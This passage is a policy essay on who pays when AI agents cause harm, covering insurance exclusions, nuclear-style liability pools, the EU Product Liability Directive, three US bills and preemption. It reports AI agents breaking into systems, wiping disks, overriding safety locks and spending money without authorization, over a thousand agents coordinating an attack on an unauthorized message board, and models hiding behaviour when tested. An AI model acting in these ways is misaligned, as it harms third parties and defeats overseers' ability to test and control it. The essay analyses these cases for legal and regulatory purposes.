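Insurance can pay victims when the company can't. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording that insurers can adopt, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. The exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the definition includes any system that is trained on data and can create text or code, so the exclusion probably applies to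 most current AI agents.

The exclusion applies to general liability policies, which ordinary businesses buy. Suppose the factory whose agent restarted a conveyor belt and injured an electrician owes him $5 million but has only $500,000 in assets. A normal $5 million policy would cover the full amount. If the policy contains the exclusion, he may collect only a tenth of what he is owed, unless he can also hold the model's developer liable.

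Nobody knows how common the exclusion will become. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says insurers may adopt it widely and notes that another insurer, Berkley, has written an "absolute" one. It adds that cyber and property policies may still cover some losses. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that filings for exclusions were increasing, but that how widely insurers use them might not become clear until policies came up for renewal.

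Fenwick compares the exclusions to the early history of cyber insurance. Insurers first found themselves covering hacking under policies that didn't mention it, then excluded it, and then sold separate policies for it. If AI follows the same path, the exclusions could eventually help, because an insurer selling a separate AI policy would have a reason to ask what the agent can do without approval. Until then, a business that loses its cover might restrict its agent or run it uninsured.

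The same set of new forms includes an exclusion for punitive damages, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). This has mixed consequences for Weil's proposal. A company that can't insure against punitive damages has more reason to avoid them, but a court can collect them only from the company's own assets.

Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance. In a February 2026 talk, Weil argued for requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Such insurance would ensure that victims of ordinary accidents got paid, but it would do much less about the trillion-dollar disaster. Suppose the $50 billion company had to buy $20 billion of cover. With a risk of 0.1 percent, a fair premium would be $20 million a year. Even if the insurer waived the whole premium in return for the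 precaution, the company would save only $70 million a year in premiums and expected liability, and the precaution costs $200 million. The company would need $150 billion of cover before the precaution was worth its cost, far more than the $20 billion insurers could feasibly provide.

### The nuclear precedent

Private insurers in the 1950s couldn't cover the worst possible accident at a nuclear reactor, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how schemes of this kind direct all claims to the reactor's operator, who must carry insurance and pay without proof of fault. If the damages exceed the operator's policy, the owners of all the other American reactors must contribute. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to raise more money.

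The shared layer gives each owner a reason to worry about everyone else's reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants, and Joseph Rees called his history of that period *Hostages of Each Other*. AI labs already study each other's failures, but they don't help pay for those failures.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for the developers of the most advanced models, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. An injured person would know whom to sue and wouldn't need the agent's logs to prove carelessness. However, a deployer that owed nothing would have less reason to limit what its agents could do. The factory that let its agent override the safety locks, for instance, could leave the lab to compensate the electrician. The scheme would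 therefore suit catastrophes better than ordinary accidents, but lawyers would dispute which category a case belonged in. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident".

There are also far fewer leading AI labs than reactors. If five labs each promised to pay $10 billion after an accident at any one of them, the fund would cover 5 percent of a $1 trillion loss. A limit on liability would benefit the labs, since taxpayers or victims would bear any losses above it. The fund might be most useful for giving each lab a reason to inspect the others' tests, since it would owe $10 billion if any of them had an accident.

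### When there is no developer to sue

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may be a foreign company with no business in the United States or a group of volunteers with no money. Many popular open-weight models come from China, which has no treaty with the United States on enforcing court judgments, so an American who wins a case against a Chinese developer could still collect nothing.

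She can usually still sue the business that deployed the model, but it may not be able to pay. Before its bankruptcy, Character.AI had cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, according to Bot Mutiny. Someone harmed by one of those models might have no company like Google to sue. Under product law, some states let an injured person sue a retailer when the manufacturer is bankrupt or out of the court's reach. Applying the same rule to AI agents would give deployers a reason to choose models from developers that could help pay damages.

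That doesn't help if the deployer is a criminal or a hobbyist running a downloaded agent. The victim could sue the developer if it is a rich American company, but the developer can't recall the copies and may have earned nothing from them. Heavy liability might persuade such companies to stop publishing their most capable models. But this would make dangerous agents rarer only if users couldn't get equally capable ones from a developer that no court can reach.

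## Would new liability laws or regulators do better?

New liability laws could help many people who now can't prove their case against an AI company or can't get compensation for the kind of loss they suffered. They would do much less about disasters too large for any company to pay for, which regulators are better suited to prevent. The European Union has passed a new liability law that takes effect on December 9, 2026. The US Congress has several proposals but has passed none.

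The proposals differ a good deal in how they treat strangers. Suppose a marketing company buys an AI agent and asks it to find out what local dentists charge. The agent guesses a password, gets into a dental practice's computers and wipes a disk. The practice, a company, spends $60,000 rebuilding its records. A receptionist loses ten years of family photos she kept on the same disk. In the United States today, the practice's negligence claim could fail under the economic loss rule, and its hacking claim could fail because nobody intended the break-in.

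### Europe's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It requires manufacturers to pay for certain kinds of harm caused by their defective products, even if they were careful. The directive lists software as a product, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the directive's introduction treats AI developers as manufacturers. A company sued under the directive therefore can't argue, as Character Technologies did, that software isn't a product.

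An AI lab is also liable if its model is a component that makes somebody else's agent defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative as well. Volunteers who give away open-source software are exempt, but a company that builds their software into its own product isn't.

The directive makes evidence much easier to get. A claimant who presents a plausible case can have the court order the company to disclose relevant documents. This is a big change for most European countries, which have nothing as broad as American discovery. If the company doesn't hand over the documents, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. An agent that breaks into a computer when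 its user wanted a price list seems to have obviously malfunctioned, so the receptionist wouldn't have to explain how the model works.

A further presumption covers cases that are too technical to prove in the normal way. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. This is an easier test than the usual one in Germany and some other European countries, where judges normally want to be close to certain.

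The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it has to supply the evidence. An American claimant would probably lose if a better design would have cut an agent's failure rate only from 4 percent to 3 percent. Under the directive, if a claimant in the same position proved a defect, the court would presume that it caused her injury, provided the injury was of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The company could use the failure rates to rebut that presumption, but it would have to produce its test results.

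A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given what scientists and engineers knew. If an agent runs on the company's own servers, the company must prove this for the whole time it controls the agent, not just for the day of release. A lab could hardly use this defense if it kept running the model after rivals had reported the same problem. The company is also responsible if it fails to supply updates the product needs to stay safe.

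The directive's main weakness is the limited list of losses it covers. Only individuals can claim, so the dental practice gets nothing. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data. The receptionist can claim for her photos, but she may not get much, because national law decides whether their sentimental value counts. The Ohio customer who lost $82,000 to a forged invoice couldn't have used the directive even if she had lived in Spain, because her loss was purely financial. Agents routinely handle money and business data, so the directive leaves out some of the losses they seem most likely to cause.

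Where the directive applies, a company can't limit its liability by contract. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by blaming a third party, such as a criminal who planted malicious instructions in an email. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible.

Each EU country has to write the directive's rules into its own law by December 9, and governments often miss such deadlines. Germany published a draft law in September 2025. Where a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Products on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules, but this should matter less every month because companies replace their models so often.

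In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped the dental practice. It would have covered companies as well as individuals, and any loss that national law compensates. Claimants would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful behavior. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was dropping the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The practice would therefore depend on its own country's negligence law. A French court would be more willing than a German one to compensate a purely financial loss.

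### Three American bills

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) is the most detailed of the American proposals. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about its product, or, even without proof of carelessness, for selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. On a blog about drug and medical device law, Bexis (2025) points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. That should matter little for software. Bexis also objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court has established liability. That's true, but Congress might wait a long time for a verdict if companies keep settling.

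The bill would remove several of the obstacles that now defeat claimants:

- **Financial losses.** The definition of harm includes financial injury, which would get the Ohio customer around the economic loss rule.
- **Surprising behavior.** A product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it, so a developer couldn't say that a behavior wasn't part of the design because nobody planned it. For a careless design, though, the claimant would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable.
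- **Contract terms.** A provider couldn't enforce a term that waives a customer's rights, rules out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limits its liability. That probably covers the arbitration clauses, class waivers and $100 caps in current AI contracts.
- **Missing developers.** If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would have to pay in its place. Foreign developers would also have to name a US resident who can receive legal papers.

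Under the bill, a business that deploys an agent would otherwise be liable only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Carelessly giving the agent access to everything is neither, so the bill would not make the business liable for that. A victim could still sue under state negligence law, which the bill leaves in place unless the two conflict.

The dental practice might not be able to sue under the bill. The headings refer to liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. The receptionist could sue over her photos, but the practice would have to persuade a judge that Congress meant to include companies. Hugging Face would have the same problem. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could easily correct it.

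Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the end of September 2026. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reports that the bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, and describes it as already introduced. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators planned to introduce it.

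Accounts of the standard differ too. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says that AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A company is reckless, rather than just careless, if it knows about a serious risk and ignores it. If the bill requires recklessness, the dental practice would have to show that the developer knew its model tended to break into other people's systems. In that case, a lab that made an honest but clumsy attempt to contain its model would avoid liability. The marketing company would probably avoid liability under either version, because asking for a price list isn't reckless.

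Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. Of the three bills, this one would help the practice most, because the practice could win without showing what the developer should have done differently. It would still have to prove that the agent wiped the disk and find out whose agent it was.

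| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Developers and operators | Developers |
| For what | Injury, distress, and damage to property, finances or reputation | Hacking by agents | Harm caused by agents |
| Standard | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Recklessness, or a failure to set reasonable limits | Liable even with reasonable care |
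| Who could bring a case | Individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Third parties who suffer harm |
| Status in early December 2026 | In the Senate since September 2025, not passed | Announced around the end of September 2026, not passed | Discussion draft |
| The dental practice | May be unable to sue | Must probably prove recklessness | Has the easiest claim |

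None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Supporters of the AI LEAD Act would have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring.

### Courts or regulators?

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this approach to cause conflicts over who pays.

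Bessent's principle is sensible for ordinary accidents, but existing law doesn't fully carry it out. An agent's creators often aren't liable for financial losses or for an intrusion that nobody intended, and their contracts can cap much of their remaining liability. The AI LEAD Act would come closer to his principle than the existing law he was defending. Most of the existing liability law is state law, so an administration that relies on it can't consistently support a federal law that overrides it.

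The White House has also asked AI companies to make safety commitments, and on September 29 it announced that executives had signed a set that President Trump called "morally binding". A court can't enforce a moral obligation, but a company that advertised its commitments and then ignored them might face a deception claim.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave a Senate subcommittee a different argument for the courts the next day. He thinks the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to cover new technology. The Snapchat parents' case supports him, since the judges didn't wait for Congress to write a law about speed filters. But judges can't remove the intent requirement from the federal hacking law, because it is a statute. So Ohm wants Congress to let people sue AI developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack.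 He also proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths that result from such incidents.

Others at the hearing wanted outsiders to examine models before anyone gets hurt. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted companies to disclose their incident logs to outsiders. Senator Richard Blumenthal promoted a bill he is sponsoring with Hawley that would have the Department of Energy set up a program to test advanced AI.

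Lawmakers can support both testing and lawsuits, and Hawley is sponsoring bills for both. A 2023 proposal from Senator Blumenthal's office combined licensing and testing before release with a right for private citizens to sue. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on AI agents from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also favors looking at combined approaches.

A regulator's main advantage is that it can act even when no one has been harmed. It can also demand information that no claimant would know to ask for. After the Hugging Face break-in, the research group METR found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorized message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). About 700 of the agents carried out the attack. The public learned this from an investigation rather than a lawsuit, and an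 agency with legal powers could order such an investigation without the company's consent.

But a test is useful only if the model behaves normally while taking it. Hobbhahn told the senators that models are getting better at noticing when developers are testing them and may hide what they would otherwise do. A model could behave perfectly in the government's test and then break into a hospital's computer systems and injure someone. Courts look at what the agent did, so good behavior during a test wouldn't mislead them in the same way. This is a good reason to keep lawsuits available even for models that have passed an inspection.

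### Would stricter liability hold back innovation?

Several Republican senators at the hearing worried about losing to China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and developing its capabilities to avoid falling behind. In a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors of the AI LEAD Act reply that their bill doesn't stop companies from innovating and only gives them a reason to build safe systems.

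The history of medical implants shows that liability can drive out useful suppliers, while the study of mass lawsuits over other devices found a delay followed by what seem to be safer products. The outcomes differed partly because of who had to pay, since the implant suppliers had little revenue at stake.

An AI lab could face a milder version of the same problem under the CLAIM Act. Suppose a startup pays a lab $50,000 a year for its model, and the lab expects the startup's agents to cause $80,000 of harm. If the lab is strictly liable for all of it, it will raise the price, demand better safeguards or drop the customer. Better safeguards would be the best result. Dropping the customer would also be reasonable if the $80,000 estimate is accurate and the agents do little good for anyone else. But it would be wasteful if the lab dropped all its startup customers because it couldn't tell the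 careful ones from the careless ones.

But small companies already bear some of this cost. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto startups that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. If that is common, making the developer liable would take a burden off small companies. The institute proposes strict liability only when the most powerful AI systems cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out nearly everything a startup would do.

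The argument about China is weaker than it sounds for agents sold in the United States. A Chinese company that sells an agent to Americans would face the same rules as an American one, and under the AI LEAD Act it couldn't offer the agent until it had named someone to receive legal papers, though collecting damages from it would be harder. The argument is stronger for research and for models that anyone can download, because a Chinese competitor can often avoid American courts more easily than an American lab can.

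A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025 would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish a description of the model and its main design specifications, PYMNTS reported. The bill, as printed by the U.S. Senate, would also override claims under state law over these errors, except for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use.

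That trade seems bad for patients. A doctor can use the published information to choose a better product, but if that product harms a patient anyway, she loses her claim against the company that could fix it. She could still sue the doctor. That would make doctors more careful about relying on AI, which is probably what Lummis wants, but it wouldn't fix the product for other doctors' patients.

### Should following the rules protect a company?

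If Congress creates an AI regulator, companies will argue that nobody should be able to sue them over a model the regulator has accepted. They can argue that federal law preempts the state law the lawsuit is based on. Or they can use a compliance defense, which leaves the state law in place, and argue that they aren't liable because they followed a regulation.

The Supreme Court rejected a preemption argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000, and a physician assistant injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her hand and then her forearm. A jury awarded her $7.4 million because the manufacturer, Wyeth, hadn't warned strongly enough against that method of injection.

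Wyeth argued that it couldn't be liable for a warning label that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. The Court disagreed, six to three. The agency's rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have refused. The majority also thought that lawsuits helped the agency by uncovering unknown hazards, since it had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs.

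The result was different for devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, because Congress had written an explicit preemption clause for them. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because they had to copy the brand-name label and couldn't improve it on their own. As a result, a patient's right to sue could depend on whether the pharmacist had given her the brand-name drug or the generic.

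An AI company that can add a spending limit to its agent at any time is in Wyeth's position. But if an agency approved one exact version of a model and prohibited any change without a new review, the company could argue that, like the generic drug makers, it had no lawful way to make its product safer. Congress could avoid this by letting companies add safeguards immediately and tell the agency afterward.

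The federal drafts of 2026 take different approaches to state law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ordinary negligence law doesn't specifically regulate AI, so the Ohio customer's claims would probably survive. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, is a closer case because it is specifically about AI but governs lawsuits rather than model development.

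In return, the draft would require large developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

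A March draft called the Trump America AI Act would override certain state AI regulations but let states pass stronger protections. It would also impose a duty of care on developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm thinks state law may still apply broadly because of a clause preserving general state laws.

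Senate negotiators were discussing a third plan in September. The plan would create a duty to design advanced models to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on lawsuits would depend heavily on the wording. In *Riegel*, the Court decided that a clause overriding state "requirements" also covered the duties that judges and juries enforce in injury cases. A similar word in an AI law could end many claims even if the law didn't mention lawsuits.

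The AI LEAD Act's approach is the most favorable to claimants. It would let states add stronger protections. A product that broke a safety rule would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product followed the rule, the court could consider that, but the claimant could still win. The EU directive's compliance defense is also narrow, protecting a company only when obeying the law made the product defective.

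The case for a broader defense is that a regulator may already have weighed a product's risks against its benefits, which a jury that sees only the injured person may do badly. A company's protection should therefore depend on what the regulator examined. A jury should take inspectors' conclusion seriously if they tested whether an agent could escape onto the internet and had full access to the company's own results. But if they only checked that the company had published a safety plan, their approval does almost nothing to explain why the agent wiped a dentist's disk. The voluntary reviews that Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 shouldn't give a company immunity either, since it didn't have to submit all its models or wait for the results.

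### Which harms suit which system?

Shavell's four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation give different answers for ordinary accidents and catastrophes.

| Consideration | Ordinary harm, such as the wiped disk | Catastrophe, such as a blackout across several countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The provider, from its logs. Favors liability. | The lab knows its own model best, but an agency could compare every lab's tests. Unclear. |
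| Can the company pay? | Usually, if it is large or insured. Favors liability. | No. Strongly favors regulation. |
| Will victims sue? | Over large losses, yes. Over small ones, rarely. Mixed. | Yes, but most would collect little. Favors regulation. |
| Which system costs less to run? | Courts, unless millions of people each lose a little. Mostly favors liability. | Regulation, because there are few leading labs to inspect. |

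Liability is a better main tool than regulation for an accident like the dentist's. An official in Washington doesn't know how a marketing company has set up its agent, and couldn't feasibly write rules for every possible task. The dental practice knows what it lost and has a reason to sue for it.

Lawsuits work less well for small losses, because few victims sue. OpenAI's early agent, Operator, reportedly spent a user's money without authorization. A rule that agents must ask before paying a new merchant would cost companies little and be easy to check. Alternatively, Congress could ban class-action waivers in AI contracts and leave the rest to the courts. The AI LEAD Act takes this second approach. Its advantage is that nobody has to predict which mistakes agents will make.

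For catastrophes, the biggest problem with liability is that the company can't pay for all the harm. The $50 billion company that risked a $1 trillion disaster faced expected losses of only $50 million a year, against $1 billion a year in expected harm. The CLAIM Act would make lawsuits easier to win, but it wouldn't close that gap, because the company still couldn't pay more than it has. An inspection program that cost $100 million a year would prevent more harm than it cost if it cut the risk by just over a tenth.

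That calculation assumes the inspectors can recognize a dangerous model. If models hide dangerous behavior during tests, the program might cut the risk by much less and create false confidence. An agency would therefore need to do more than test models just before release. Hobbhahn's embedded evaluators could watch a model throughout its development. Inspectors could also check controls that work however the model behaves, for example by confirming that a test environment has no internet connection.

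The two systems can also make each other more effective. If a regulator required that kind of isolation and a lab ignored it, a person hurt by the escaped agent could use the violation to establish a defect under either the EU directive or the AI LEAD Act. Inspectors could also learn from documents in an ordinary lawsuit about a weakness they hadn't thought to test.
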